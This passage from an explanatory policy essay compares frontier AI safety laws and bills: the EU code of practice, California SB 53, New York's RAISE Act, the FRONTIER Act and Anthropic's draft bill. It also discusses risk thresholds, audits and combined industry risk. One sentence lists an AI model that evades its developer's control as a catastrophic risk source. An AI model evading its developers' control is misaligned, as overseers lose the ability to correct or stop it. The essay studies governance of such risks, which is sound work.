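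A public body has to make the estimate for the whole market, because that estimate depends on unreleased products that companies would not want to show their competitors.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the whole calculation. Companies that sign it agree to model systemic risks, estimate their probability and severity, and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. But the estimates may be qualitative, and each company defines its own acceptance criteria, usually as levels of capability. Jackson and colleagues note that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Signing is voluntary, although the code gives companies a recognised way to show they meet their duties under the AI Act.

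California's SB 53 also lets developers choose their thresholds. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify AI models with potentially catastrophic capabilities. A developer can raise a threshold after a bad result, but it must publish the new version of the framework and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. These publications amount to a basic public log. The developer may leave out details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but must describe and justify the omissions as far as it safely can.

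New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks and report serious incidents. By June 2026 Illinois lawmakers had also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill deals with audits. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor has to check. If the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a very lax framework can pass.

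The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and concluded that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. For now, an auditor can check a developer's arithmetic, sources and record of changes, but often cannot tell whether an estimate is right.

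Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, although several proposals were circulating. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks that include their own thresholds, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would give the government a larger role. It defines the term "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess developers, and that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic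 risk".

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the bill, based on a report by Politico. The government could block an AI model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

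Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Because Anthropic would be subject to the law it proposes, legislators should examine especially carefully the conditions under which the government could act.

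The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion also appear in SB 53 and the Great American AI Act. As in OpenAI's governance framework, they define how severe an event must be but don't set a tolerable probability for it. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, uses the same figures, which he took from frontier AI laws, to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident. He also expects such an event to happen eventually, but his definition doesn't depend on that forecast.

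Words such as "foreseeable", "material" and "imminent" do not specify a probability. "Imminent" describes timing, so a 0.1% chance of disaster next week is more imminent than a 60% chance in three years, though much less likely. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would apparently have to decide how likely a disaster must be before the government can act, so two judges could accept the same 2% estimate and reach opposite decisions.

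Legislators could turn the definition into a risk threshold by adding a maximum yearly probability, such as 1% for each developer. They should first calculate the combined risk across the industry. If five developers each reached the maximum and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event would be about 4.9% a year and about 40% over a decade.
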